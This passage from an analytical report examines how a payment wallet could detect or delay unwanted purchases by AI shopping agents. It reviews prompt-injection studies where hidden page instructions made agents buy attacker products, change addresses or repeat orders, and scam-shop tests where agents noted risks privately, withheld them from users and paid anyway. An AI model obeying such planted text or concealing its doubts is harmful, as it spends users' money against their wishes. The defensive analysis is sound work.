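Riskified's figures on risk are weaker evidence. Its marketing chief, Jeff Otto, says that visitors referred by AI models were 2.3 times as risky as visitors from Google search at a large ticket seller, and 1.8 times as risky at an electronics merchant (Ionescu, 2025). Many of these visitors may have been people who followed a chatbot's link and completed the purchase themselves. The article doesn't explain how Riskified measured risk, and the company chose which two merchants to mention. Riskified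 also benefits if merchants worry about agents, since it has a product for screening orders from AI agents, described in *Spreedly adds Riskified fraud checks for AI agent orders* (Pincovski, 2026).

### Agents choose differently from people and from each other

Even with the same request, an agent may not pick what Ilse would. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus for products such as a monitor or a hiking jacket. Agents then repeated the tasks using profiles of the same people. An agent and a person chose the same product in only 1.3% of cases. Amazon's huge catalogue explains some of this, since two people with the same tastes could easily choose different monitors. But duplicates also made up 45% of the agents' choices, compared with 23% of the people's.

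*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured what influences a choice between two similar products. Seventeen models made such choices in more than 80,000 trials, and 30 people judged the same pairs. A higher customer rating made people 5 percentage points more likely to choose a product, and it made one model, o4 Mini, 81 points more likely to do so. The average effect of rating, price, viewing order and persuasive wording was about 7 points for people and between 13 and 31 points for the models.

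Different models also prefer different products. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows and shuffled their positions between trials. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to choose it. The study had no human shoppers for comparison.

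An agent may not compare more shops than Ilse does. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market with 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by agents. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many search results they received. They accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, which gave businesses that replied quickly a large advantage over cheaper or better ones. Ilse's rate of one new merchant in five purchases could therefore rise or fall once her agent takes over.

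When an agent shops for someone, the amounts spent may change less than the merchants used. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, added short sales claims to one of two matched products and raised its price until agents chose it only half the time. Over 113,472 trials, six kinds of wording each led agents to choose the product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal. Premiums of between 1.6% and 21.4%, depending on the wording, reduced that to half. The largest premium would turn a €30 purchase into one of about €36, which is well within Ilse's normal range.

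Most of the models in these studies are one or two generations old, so the exact numbers will have changed. The finding most likely to last is that switching models can change what a person's agent buys.

### What a model update does

When Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with the official release during their study, Allouah and colleagues reran some of the tests with the same products. The most popular toilet paper changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft, and one fitness watch's share fell by 25 percentage points. The preview version had a slight bias against the top row of the page, while the official release had a bias toward it. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, which were not updated, showed almost no change between two rounds of tests about seven weeks apart.

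An update therefore breaks exchangeability, because purchases from before and after it come from different habits. Suppose Ilse's agent reorders eight household items a month, and an update leads it to buy three of them from shops she has never used. Under the merchant rule, she would get three extra questions that month, and none about those shops after she approved them. If the same happened to all 10,000 customers of her wallet, they would get 30,000 extra questions.

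The agent's developer can make an update less surprising by running last month's requests through the old and new versions, without buying anything, and counting how many carts differ. The wallet should also record which version made each purchase, to help distinguish a change in the model from a change in Ilse's habits.

### Four possible baselines

The wallet has at least four things it could compare a new purchase with:

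| Baseline | With no data | How fast it adapts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own history | Can import months of card payments | Slowly, as the agent's purchases gradually outnumber the old ones | Treats the agent's normal habits as strange |
| The agent's history for that person | Starts empty and needs about four months to reach 100 purchases | Within weeks, but may have to start again after an update | Gives little protection at first |
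| Other users of the same agent | Ready on the first day if the agent already has customers | Within a day or two | Hides a fault that affects everyone |
| The stated task | Needs no history | Immediately, with each new request | Says little if the request is vague |

The third baseline is fast because it draws on so many purchases. Ten thousand customers like Ilse would make more than 8,000 a day, enough to show that an update has changed which shops the agent tends to buy from. But if the update also made every agent buy ten packs of cartridges instead of one, ten packs would soon look normal. This baseline also can't show that a purchase is unusual for Ilse.

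Comparing the purchase with the stated task would reveal the problem with the ten packs if she had asked for one. This comparison works less well for a standing instruction such as "keep us in coffee", which sets neither a price nor a quantity. Changing the wording of an instruction can also make the agent's own history out of date. Cherep and colleagues found that adding one sentence, such as one saying that the user was on a tight budget, could override most other considerations.

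It makes sense to use each baseline where it works best. The wallet can first check every purchase against the task. It can still use Ilse's history to recognize familiar shops, since her pharmacy doesn't become riskier when an agent buys from it. For amounts and times, it can start with data from other users of the same agent and give her agent's record more weight as that record grows.

### Slow and fast updating

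The wallet must also decide how quickly new purchases should change the baseline. Suppose Ilse buys household goods from one shop every week, and the wallet pauses any order above 1.5 times a moving average:

new average = (1 − w) × old average + w × latest order

The weight *w* is 0.05 for a slow baseline and 0.30 for a fast one. Both start at €40, and Ilse approves every order the wallet pauses.

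First, the agent starts combining her small orders, and the weekly total jumps to €100 for good. After *n* of these orders, the average is

100 − 60 × (1 − w)ⁿ

The pauses stop once the baseline passes €66.67, because a €100 order is then less than 1.5 times the baseline. The fast baseline takes two orders to reach that point. The slow one takes 12, so she gets questions for nearly three months about shopping she is happy with.

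Suppose instead that the shop is dishonest and gradually steers the agent towards more expensive brands and bigger packs, keeping each order just under the cutoff. Each order is then almost 1.5 times the average, so the average grows by a factor of about 1 + 0.5*w* a week.

| | Slow, w = 0.05 | Fast, w = 0.30 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions after an honest jump to €100 | 12 | 2 |
| Weekly growth the seller can achieve | 2.5% | 15% |
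| First order of €200 that causes no pause | 50th | 10th |

With the fast baseline, the seller reaches €200 in ten weeks, by which time the nine earlier orders have cost Ilse about €650 more than usual. With the slow baseline, the seller needs almost a year to reach €200. A weight in between reduces one problem only by making the other worse.

A better solution is to add a second reference point that moves only when Ilse deliberately changes it. Suppose the wallet uses the fast average but also pauses any order above twice the level she last confirmed, a limit of €80 at the start. The dishonest shop could charge about €60, €69 and €79 before its fourth order, at €91, caused a pause. After the honest jump, the first €100 order would also cause a pause, and the wallet could ask whether this is now her usual weekly amount. If she says yes, the wallet resets both the average and the confirmed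 level to €100, so the same order wouldn't cause a pause the next week.

The wallet can also compare prices with a source outside Ilse's purchases, such as a public price list. Srivastava and Paul point out that a patient seller can't shift such a list without changing the price for every buyer. This comparison would reveal a shop that charged her agent more than its advertised price, but not one that talked the agent into buying a larger pack.

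### Whether an approval makes a purchase normal

The second reference point helps only if Ilse really intends the new amount when she confirms it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests from AI agents and surveyed 115 more. About a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time, and 21% approved requests by default. One interviewee who kept seeing similar requests said, "So after that, I stopped caring." Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure, and that software should not treat them as a stable preference.

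The study relies on self-reports, and coding agents ask far more questions than a shopping agent should. Shoppers may also pay more attention when their own money is at stake. Even so, a single approval is fairly weak evidence that a purchase is fine. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers given a conventional prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests. If people answered purchase questions the same way, an approval would lower the chance that a purchase is bad only from 10% to about 6%. Ten approvals in a row aren't ten separate pieces of evidence, because someone who approves out of habit will do so every time.

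The wallet could therefore offer two kinds of approval. "Yes, this time" would let the order through but leave the baseline unchanged until Ilse had kept the goods for 30 days without complaining. "Yes, and don't ask about this shop again below €120" would change the baseline immediately. The drawback of the waiting period is that, if she ordered weekly, she could get five questions before the first purchase counted, unless she chose the second answer.

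Refusals are ambiguous too. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued in another way. A shopping agent might respond to a refusal by ordering the same item from another shop. When Ilse refuses a purchase, the wallet should ask whether she objects to the item, the shop or the price, and apply her answer to the agent's next attempt.

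## Whether triggers catch purchases induced by hidden instructions or scam shops

A third party can also change what Ilse's agent buys. In *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as a product review, and the agent follows them as if Ilse had written them. A *scam merchant* takes payment for goods it will never deliver, or on terms it has disguised. Scam shops were built to fool people, but they often fool agents too.

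### What hidden instructions make agents buy

In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) present StakeBench, a set of 264 attacks on agents in a simulated online shop. They tested two programs that operate a web browser, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran every attack three times on each of the four combinations, for a total of 3,168 runs.

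When the instructions were in the shop's own pages, the attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the combination. Some aimed at other things, such as getting the agent to reveal personal details. Those aimed at orders had these success rates:

| What the attack made the agent do | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|
| Buy the product the attacker preferred | 83–100% | 53–75% |
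| Change the delivery address or a similar detail | 0–89% | 83–86% |
| Place several orders instead of one | 0–67% | 14–75% |

Each range covers two versions of the attack on both browser programs. The differences are large enough that one agent's result is weak evidence about another's, even if both use the same model.

Attacks on the choice of product were also hard to notice. They disrupted the user's task in only about 10% of runs, so the user would usually have received an order confirmation and a usable product. One reason is that some requests allowed the agent to buy something else if the reviews recommended it. In a separate test, success fell from 78% to 66% when the request no longer authorised the agent to pay with the account's saved details.

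Attacks succeeded in 71% of runs on BrowserUse and 79% on NanoBrowser when the attacker's product was in the same category as the one the user wanted, and in 31% and 28% when it was in a different category. If attackers tried both equally often, about 72% of the successful attacks would use a product from the same category, which the category rule can't detect. Attackers who knew these rates would have little reason to use a product from a different category.

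A product's picture can also steer an agent. With a misleading image, BrowserUse running GPT-5 chose a 15-pack of cola in 77% of 30 runs, up from 10%. A low customer rating reduced this to 23%. Software that scans only a page's text would miss the manipulation, and a trigger for unusual purchases might not catch it either, because a pack of cola is an ordinary thing to buy.

### A $14 shirt becomes a $50 one

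In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that work gradually over several pages. In one example, an agent had to find a quick-drying T-shirt for under $70 and keep the cost down. It bought one for $13.71 on normal pages, but chose a $49.99 one when the pages kept promoting better quality.

The more expensive shirt was still $20 below the user's maximum price. It would also be well within Ilse's usual range, so neither a fixed limit of €100 nor any of the anomaly triggers based on all her purchases would pause the purchase.

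Attacks of this kind succeeded against Qwen-3 in 92% of cases, GPT-4o in 79%, GPT-5.1 in 74% and Llama 3.1 in 67%, but against Gemini 3 Flash in only 16% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 5%. Repeating the user's request to the agent at every step cut the rate for GPT-5.1 to 31%.

### Fake shops and newer models

Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes a 2025 test of Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Guardio built a fake Walmart shop and asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. Comet sometimes refused and sometimes asked the user to complete the checkout, but in other runs it entered the saved address and card details and placed the order without asking. Guardio sells protection against scams and gives no counts, so the test shows that this failure could happen but not how often it did.

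Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScamWorld*, provide rates for newer models. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and had agents carry out ordinary requests on them. The table shows how often each agent completed the payment or other harmful final step:

| Model | All scams | Goods that never arrive | Subscription traps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 16% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 24% | 12% |
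| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 27% | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 36% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 33% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 49% | 34% |

Most of these are their makers' smaller, cheaper models. The rates could still be too low for actual scam shops, because every rebuilt site showed a warning sign before the final step, and the researchers had to add that sign themselves on about half of the sites. An actual scam shop may show nothing wrong until the parcel fails to arrive.

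In 45% of the runs where the scam worked, the agent had noted a specific risk and gone ahead anyway. Some agents treated the user's spending limit as permission to pay unexpected fees or private individuals. If Ilse sets a fixed limit of "up to €40" to restrict her agent, it may take that as approval for anything costing €39.

Adding one sentence to the user's request, warning the agent that some sites may be scams and telling it to check before paying, reduced the rate of successful scams by 24 percentage points. Without the warning, scams succeeded about 25% of the time on average across the three models tested (Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash), so very few still worked with it. The warning also reduced the rate of completed tasks on legitimate sites by 3 points. A wallet or agent developer could add such a sentence to every shopping request without asking the user anything.

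The strongest current models are harder to cheat, at least in small purchases of data. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, some of whom overcharged, billed twice or posed as another payee. GPT-6 Astra avoided every trap in 127 encounters. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon each accepted one wrong delivery but made no payment or budget errors. GPT-6 Luna passed only 2 of the 26 tasks designed around dishonest sellers.

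Models from the same company also differed. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent already had, Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid on all nine occasions and Claude Opus 5.5 on none. Over all 12 models, this trick worked in 52 of 108 encounters. (In one case the repeat charge was $0.001, while Opus paid another seller $0.010 for the same data, so the agent that fell for the trick spent less.)

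Chen and colleagues work for the company that runs the gateway through which they accessed the models, and their results for purchases of a tenth of a cent may not apply to something as expensive as a sofa. Their advice to give an agent spending authority according to how its model performs in tests still seems sensible. A wallet could use stricter triggers for agents that run on cheaper models, and tighten an agent's triggers if its developer switches to a cheaper one.

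### Which trigger would fire

None of these experiments used a novelty or anomaly trigger to pause purchases, so the middle three columns below are inferred from how each trigger works. Only the last column reports test results, and it shows how often agents went along with the scam or attack, not how often a trigger caught it.

| Induced purchase | Merchant or category rule | Amount triggers | Cart-change trigger | How often agents went along |
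|---|---|---|---|---|
| €38 cartridges from a fake shop | Merchant rule fires | Nothing fires | Nothing fires | 16–49% (Wu and colleagues) |
| Attacker's choice of item at a familiar shop | Nothing fires | Nothing fires | Fires only if the user approved another item first | 53–100% (Wang and colleagues) |
| Dearer item within the normal range | Nothing fires | Nothing fires | Fires only if the swap comes after the first quote | 5–92% (Jiang and colleagues) |
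| Ten packs instead of one | Nothing fires | Fires if the total is high enough | Fires if the quantity rises after the first quote | Not tested in this form |
| Three orders instead of one | Nothing fires | A rolling total may fire | Nothing fires | 0–75% (Wang and colleagues) |
| €900 of gift cards | Category rule fires if the user has never bought any | Most fire | Nothing fires | Not tested |
| Hidden subscription | Merchant rule fires if the shop is new | Nothing fires | Fires if the cart data show repeat payments | 12–38% (Wu and colleagues) |
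| Changed delivery address | Nothing fires | Nothing fires | Fires | 0–89% (Wang and colleagues) |

Only the merchant rule catches the fake shop, which is a good reason to keep it despite its five questions a month. The rule works only if the wallet identifies the shop as new, and loose name matching can treat a shop with a lookalike name as one already known.

The cart-change trigger works well against a changed address because an address is easy to compare and seldom changes for an innocent reason. But the agent might enter the attacker's address before the shop gives its first quote, leaving no change to detect. The wallet can catch this by comparing the address with Ilse's saved addresses.

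A limit on the rolling total can let repeat orders through. If an attack makes the agent place three €38 orders for the same cartridges at the same shop, a €100 limit pauses only the third, which would bring the total to €114. By then the agent has already bought one unwanted set. A rule that pauses any identical order within a day would stop the second.

Gift cards look like the easiest case in the table, but none of these experiments tested them.

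Almost no triggers fire in the rows for the wrong item and the more expensive item, and in some tests agents went along with these most often. Those tests used older models than the fake-shop tests, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

### Unusual is not the same as unwanted

The main limit of these triggers is that they compare a purchase with the user's past rather than with what the user wants now. Suppose Ilse asks her agent to buy her niece a €250 telescope from an astronomy shop she has never used. The merchant rule and her €100 limit both pause the purchase, even though she wants it. The next day, a planted review leads the agent to buy a €36 cartridge from her usual shop, and no trigger pauses the purchase even though the brand doesn't fit her filter and she doesn't want it.

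Changing the cutoffs can't correct both mistakes. A looser rule would let the telescope through but still miss the cartridges, and a rule strict enough to catch the cartridges would also pause nearly every €36 order from that shop.

Behaviour-based scoring has a similar weakness, because an attacker can get Ilse's agent to pick one cartridge over another without making it behave strangely. This may explain why the ACAGS simulation detected only 72% of manipulated agents.

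Comparing the cart with her request would catch the wrong cartridge if she had named her filter model. The comparison should use only the request and the merchant's signed cart, because a checker that also read the planted review could be misled by it too. If she had asked for "whichever one reviewers like best", however, the attacker's product might satisfy the request. The comparison also wouldn't catch the fake shop, since its cart contains exactly what she asked for. The comparison therefore works best together with the merchant rule, which checks the seller rather than the goods.

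A wallet could also use a separate model to check whether a new shop looks like a scam. When Wu and colleagues asked their agents directly whether sites were scams, the agents identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those where they had earlier gone ahead. They wrongly called about 4% of legitimate sites scams on average, with a range of 0% to 9% across models.

Suppose the wallet runs this check on Ilse's 60 new merchants a year, three of which are fake, and pauses only when the answer is "scam". It would pause purchases from about three fake shops and two or three honest ones, so Ilse would get roughly five questions a year instead of 60, and more than half would be about fake shops. Real scam shops would probably get past the check more often than the rebuilt ones, whose warning signs were always visible, so it seems safer to keep asking about expensive orders from new shops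 even when the check finds nothing.

### Whether a person would refuse

Even when a trigger fires correctly, Ilse still makes the decision. The closest evidence comes from authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into making bank transfers themselves. Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025) puts the UK cost at about £0.5 billion a year, with more than 180,000 victims.

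*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) tested warnings against this fraud in a simulated banking app. Participants from a panel of UK adults each handled three payments: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop from Facebook Marketplace and a tax bill. One of the three was fraudulent and contained clues that a careful reader could spot. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the app and rewarded them for making the legitimate payments and avoiding the fraudulent one.

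The ordinary app already had warnings like those that banks use. Adding messages about how much the person could lose, and similar appeals, reduced the share of people who fell for the fraud by 18%. A version that warned only about suspicious payments and added prominent buttons to cancel or postpone reduced that share by 81%. If 50 in 100 people would have sent the money with the ordinary app, 41 would still send it with the added messages, but only nine or ten would with the targeted warnings and buttons.

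When the fraudulent payment came third instead of first, the added messages no longer had a significant effect, but the reduction with the new buttons reached 94%. This suggests that Ilse's wallet should make "Cancel" and "Decide later" at least as easy to find as "Approve", and that better wording alone won't help much.

The experiment is good evidence about the screen's design because it randomly assigned people and tested a purchase scam. But a third of the payments were fraudulent, and participants knew they were in a study. People pay less attention in ordinary life. In a survey for the fraud-prevention company Tunic Pay, only 33% of UK adults said they read fraud warnings before paying, according to The Paypers' *Research by Tunic Pay, Opinium shows banks' scam warnings fail to stop*. Axiom Economics recommends showing warnings only for higher-risk payments, partly because people get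 used to them, and notes that fewer studies have tested such measures in real use.

Banks' name checks on new payees do not catch a fake shop that has an account in its own name. There is also little evidence on how much these checks help in other cases. Akesson and colleagues wrote in 2023 that few studies had measured how well fraud controls worked.

Requiring banks to refund victims is a different measure from pausing purchases, but it has some real-world results. UK banks have had to refund most victims of this fraud since October 2024. Losses through the country's main instant-transfer system then fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, according to Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*. The refunds may not explain the whole drop, because the regulator also published data on banks' fraud performance. The result doesn't show which checks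 worked, but it suggests that payment companies can stop more fraud when they bear the loss.

### What a person can see that the agent missed

For several purchases in the table, Ilse has an advantage over her agent because she knows that she didn't ask for gift cards, that she needs one pack, not ten, and that she doesn't live at the address on the order. If a question plainly shows the item, quantity and address, she has a good chance of refusing. For the more expensive T-shirt, she would also need to see that a similar one cost $13.71, because $49.99 for a shirt is not suspicious on its own.

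A fake shop is harder to catch because it is designed to convince people. Guardio's *Fake Discount Scams* cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 36% of US adults said they had bought something online that was counterfeit or never arrived, and had not got their money back. The security company Netcraft has found 100,000 AI-generated websites imitating almost 200 brands, according to *AI makes it easier to code websites, including ones that scam consumers*. The article also describes a likely example that was the top sponsored search result for an Italian hair-care brand. If Ilse's wallet shows her the shop's own page, she will see what the scammer designed to convince her.

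The agent can make the shop look more trustworthy by recommending it. In another of Guardio's tests, Comet opened a link in a fake bank email and prompted the user to log in on the fraudulent page. The user never had to look at the sender's address, which would have been the best clue. Ilse might assume that her agent has already checked a shop it wants to buy from.

The agent may even have had doubts that it didn't pass on. Wu and colleagues found 220 runs in which an agent noted a risk and still took the harmful step. In 164 of them, the concern appeared in the model's reasoning but in none of its messages. The wallet could require the agent to list any concerns with each payment request, and show them to Ilse alongside the facts the wallet has gathered. This might expose the doubts of an agent that had merely reasoned its way into a bad purchase, though an agent under an attacker's control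 might leave them out.

How much the question helps depends on these details. Suppose 100 customers' agents each visit a shop that never delivers. At the average rate for the six newer models, 31 would try to pay, and the merchant rule would pause all 31. If customers refused 45% of those payments, as volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment did with a conventional prompt, 17 would still lose their money. If they refused 76%, as the volunteers did with a fuller prompt that included the original request, about seven would. The volunteers judged office tasks, where the original request often exposed the problem. Customers would probably approve more payments to a fake shop selling exactly what they asked for.

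## Letting a purchase proceed with time to cancel

A purchase Ilse wants won't go through if she doesn't answer the approval question in time, even if the question is clear. A *delay-and-cancel window* reverses this default. The agent places or schedules the order, the wallet notifies her, and the order goes ahead unless she cancels before the window closes.

Amazon has used both defaults. According to an older Tom's Guide tutorial, a voice order that needed a confirmation code stayed in the queue if the customer ignored the request. A 1-Click order went ahead unless the customer cancelled within 30 minutes. Amazon's newer Auto Buy feature gives customers 24 hours to cancel. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) describes a more cautious option alongside Auto Buy called Scheduled Actions, which can add items to a cart but leaves the customer to check out.

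### Three ways to create the delay

Suppose Ilse's agent finds a €40 desk lamp at a shop she has never used. Her wallet could wait before releasing the payment credential. If she cancels during the wait, the shop never receives an order, so nobody loses anything by the cancellation. The wait itself is a risk for Ilse, because the lamp may sell out or become more expensive.

The agent could instead order immediately from a shop that authorises the card but takes the money later. This fixes the price and usually reserves the lamp, and Ilse can still cancel without needing a refund. Most of the burden falls on the shop, which has to set the lamp aside and delay packing it. Ilse can't spend the reserved €40 in the meantime. A card authorisation often lapses after about a week, so this method suits cancellation windows of hours or days.

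The third option is to buy the lamp normally and rely on the right to return it. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, online shoppers can usually withdraw from a purchase within 14 days of receiving the goods, without giving a reason. The shop must refund the price and standard delivery, but the customer usually pays the return postage. Exceptions include custom-made goods, food that spoils quickly and event tickets for a fixed date. US law has no general equivalent, so online shoppers there depend on each shop's policy.

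| Method | Cost of waiting | Cost of cancelling | Works against a fake shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before ordering | Buyer risks losing the item or price | None | Yes |
| Authorise now, capture later | Shop holds stock, buyer's money is tied up | Small, mostly for the shop | No, the shop can capture at once |
| Buy, then return | None | Return postage for the buyer, delivery and handling for the shop | No, the shop can ignore the return |

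The last column gives a strong reason for having the wallet delay the payment when a shop is new. The other two methods rely on the seller to honour a cancellation, which a fake shop won't do.

The wallet should also send the notice itself. Amazon Pay, Amazon's payment service for other shops, normally emails buyers after checkout and again when the shop captures the money. But it skips the first email if the shop captures the money within five hours, according to Amazon's *Buyer communication*. In that case, the first message Ilse received would tell her the shop had already taken her money.

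### When nobody responds

Suppose the €40 lamp is on offer until this evening, and will cost €50 after that. To compare the two defaults, let

- *p* be the probability that the purchase is bad
- *L* be the loss if a bad purchase goes through
- *G* be what Ilse loses if a wanted purchase falls through
- *a* be the chance that she answers a question in time
- *w* be the chance that she reads a notice in time

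If she always decides correctly once she looks, the average losses are

question: (1 − a) × (1 − p) × G

window: (1 − w) × p × L

The window is better when the second is smaller. If she is equally likely to respond to either message, *a* and *w* cancel out, and the window is better when

p < G / (G + L)

In that case, how likely she is to look at the message affects how much she stands to lose, but not which default is better. The same is true if she sometimes approves a bad purchase after reading about it, as long as she does so equally often with both messages.

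If the lamp shop is fake, she loses €40, and if she misses the offer, she loses €10. The window is therefore better unless the chance of a bad purchase is above 10/50, or 20%. She makes three bad purchases among her 60 new merchants a year, so that chance is about 5%.

| Case | Average loss with a question | Average loss with a window |
|---|---:|---:|
| She responds to 70% of either message | €2.85 | €0.60 |
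| She answers 90% of questions but reads 50% of notices | €0.95 | €1.00 |
| The same, but the offer lasts all week, so a late answer costs only €1 | €0.10 | €1.00 |
| She responds to 70% of either, but the shop has a 40% chance of being fake | €1.80 | €4.80 |

Buying the lamp immediately without telling her would cost €2.00 on average at the 5% risk. So in the first case, asking her is worse than not checking, because it loses too many good purchases.

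The third case is probably the most common. Most household goods are still available the next day at the same price, so an unanswered question only delays the purchase. The other important assumption is how often she reads notices. People can ignore a notice without immediate consequence, so they may well read fewer notices than questions. These figures also leave out her time. Including it would favour the window, since reading a notice is quicker than answering a question.

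### How banks delay payments

Banks already delay some transfers to give customers or staff time to spot fraud:

| Country | Payments affected | Length of delay | If the customer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, since October 2024 | Transfers the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect | Up to the end of the fourth business day after the order | The bank decides |
| Singapore, since October 2025 | Transfers that take more than half the money out of a large account within 24 hours | 24 hours, unless the bank rejects the payment | The payment goes through |
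| Brazil | Suspicious payments through Pix, the instant-payment system | Up to 30 minutes by day on business days, 60 at other times | The bank decides |
| India, proposed in April 2026 | Transfers of ₹10,000 or more to people and small firms | 1 hour | The payment goes through |

The UK power is the least like a delay-and-cancel window. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) says that to delay a payment, a bank must have a factual basis for suspecting that someone has deceived the payer. The bank must establish this by the end of the next business day, tell the customer the reason for the delay, and send the money as soon as its doubts are resolved. As in the planned EU regulation, an unusual payment isn't enough by itself, since even people with predictable habits sometimes make one. The power doesn't cover ordinary card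 purchases.

Singapore's rule is closer to what a wallet would need. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025) describes the rule, which covers accounts with at least S$50,000. Once withdrawals over 24 hours exceed half the balance, the bank holds or rejects the payment that crossed that threshold and every later one. It notifies the customer at once, and the customer can cancel a held payment or wait for the bank to release it. To avoid the wait, the customer can verify the payment through a branch, a cash machine or the call centre, depending on the bank. Regular standing orders and payments to recognised billing organisations are exempt.

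In Brazil, the customer can cancel a suspicious payment while the bank is still checking it, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Manual de Tempos do Pix*. If the money has already gone, the recipient's bank can block it for up to 72 hours, according to the central bank's *Guia de implementação dos procedimentos de devolução no Pix*. Transfers between individuals are also limited by default to a total of R$1,000 between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. Under *Resolução BCB nº 142* (2021), customers who raise a limit electronically, or register a payee who may receive more than the night limit, must wait at least 24 hours for the change to take effect.

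India's plan would apply to every payee the customer has not whitelisted, not just new ones. The Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) proposes letting the payer cancel for any reason within the hour. The bank would also ask the payer to reconfirm any payment that looked suspicious. Payments to merchants would be exempt, partly because card networks and similar systems already let customers dispute them. The ₹10,000 threshold is an effective fixed limit because payments above it account for about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost.

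The Singapore bank DBS does focus on new payees. Since March 2026, customers have had to wait 12 hours after adding a transfer recipient, according to Mothership's *DBS to introduce 12-hour waiting time to increase transfer limits* (2026). The same wait applies to raising a transfer limit or changing a phone number or email address. A wallet should also impose a wait for changes to contact details, because otherwise someone who got into Ilse's account could redirect her notices before placing an order.

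### Little evidence of results, and some complaints

No one has published a good measurement of any of these rules' effects. Singapore's banks say their security measures prevented S$78 million of scam losses in the first seven months of 2025, but that was before the 24-hour hold began. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that scam and cybercrime cases fell by 17.9% in the first half of 2026. Scam cases had already fallen by 26% in the first half of 2025, so the hold may have had little to do with the 2026 drop.

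The UK evidence has a similar gap. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) assessed mandatory refunds and the publication of banks' fraud data, but not the delay power. It found some signs that stronger controls had made payments less convenient, but could not quantify the harm. The Financial Conduct Authority expects banks to record how long each delay lasted and whether the payment eventually went through. Publishing these records would give at least a rough idea of how often banks delay legitimate payments.

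Customers have complained in letters to The Straits Times that such delays slow genuine payments, including transfers to their own accounts at other banks, according to Fintech News Singapore. The banks' association and the regulator replied that a bank can't confirm who owns an account elsewhere, and that scammers sometimes move money through the victim's other accounts first. Customers can't opt out of the delays, according to OCBC's *Shared Responsibility Framework*. The regulator has since said it is reviewing the safeguards to avoid slowing legitimate transactions unnecessarily.

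A delay can also cost the customer money. Scoop's *Fraud Check Delays Well Worth The Inconvenience, Says Banking Ombudsman* describes a New Zealand case in which a customer wanted to transfer $500,000 to buy gold, and the bank refused while it checked for fraud. The exchange rate moved and he said he had to pay more, but the ombudsman scheme did not uphold his complaint about the delay. UK banks must cover interest and charges that a delay causes, such as a late-payment fee, but not losses from a missed investment.

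Delayed payments can also confuse shops. Some firms warned the Financial Conduct Authority that a merchant might assume a delayed payment had been cancelled and keep the goods, then receive the money days later. A wallet avoids this if it waits before contacting the shop.

### Purchases that don't suit a window

Concert tickets can sell out in minutes, and an air fare can change before the cancellation window closes, so Ilse may lose the purchase if the wallet waits before ordering. A seller can solve this by authorising the card and capturing the money later, but ticket sellers have little reason to hold scarce seats for someone who may cancel. For such purchases, it makes more sense to get her approval in advance, with a maximum price.

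Instant digital goods leave little time to cancel after the order, so the wallet has to wait before buying them. Tom's Guide's *What to Do About Accidental Amazon Orders*, an older article, says that Amazon would refund a video within 24 hours if the customer had not started watching it, but that most music and app purchases were final. Gift-card codes are worse, because a thief can spend one within seconds.

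The same applies to transfers that nobody can reverse. From January 2027, Banco Central do Brasil's *Resolução BCB nº 584* (2026) will require Brazilian firms to wait 24 hours after receiving a customer's funds before sending certain crypto transfers abroad or to a wallet the customer controls. The wait applies to transfers above $10,000, and to smaller ones if the firm's risk rules require it. A firm can release the money sooner if it documents its reasons.

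A cancellation window also gives no protection if the customer doesn't read the notice. Auto Buy requests can stay active for six months, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*, so a customer may have forgotten the request by the time the order goes through. Amazon then charges the customer's default card and ships to their default address. If that address is out of date and the customer misses the notice, the parcel goes to the wrong place.

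An agent that reads Ilse's email could hide the notice from her, for instance by archiving it as routine. The wallet should therefore notify her through its own app and make sure that the agent can't shorten the cancellation window. The Reserve Bank of India worries that a fraudster could similarly persuade a victim to whitelist the payment and skip the delay.

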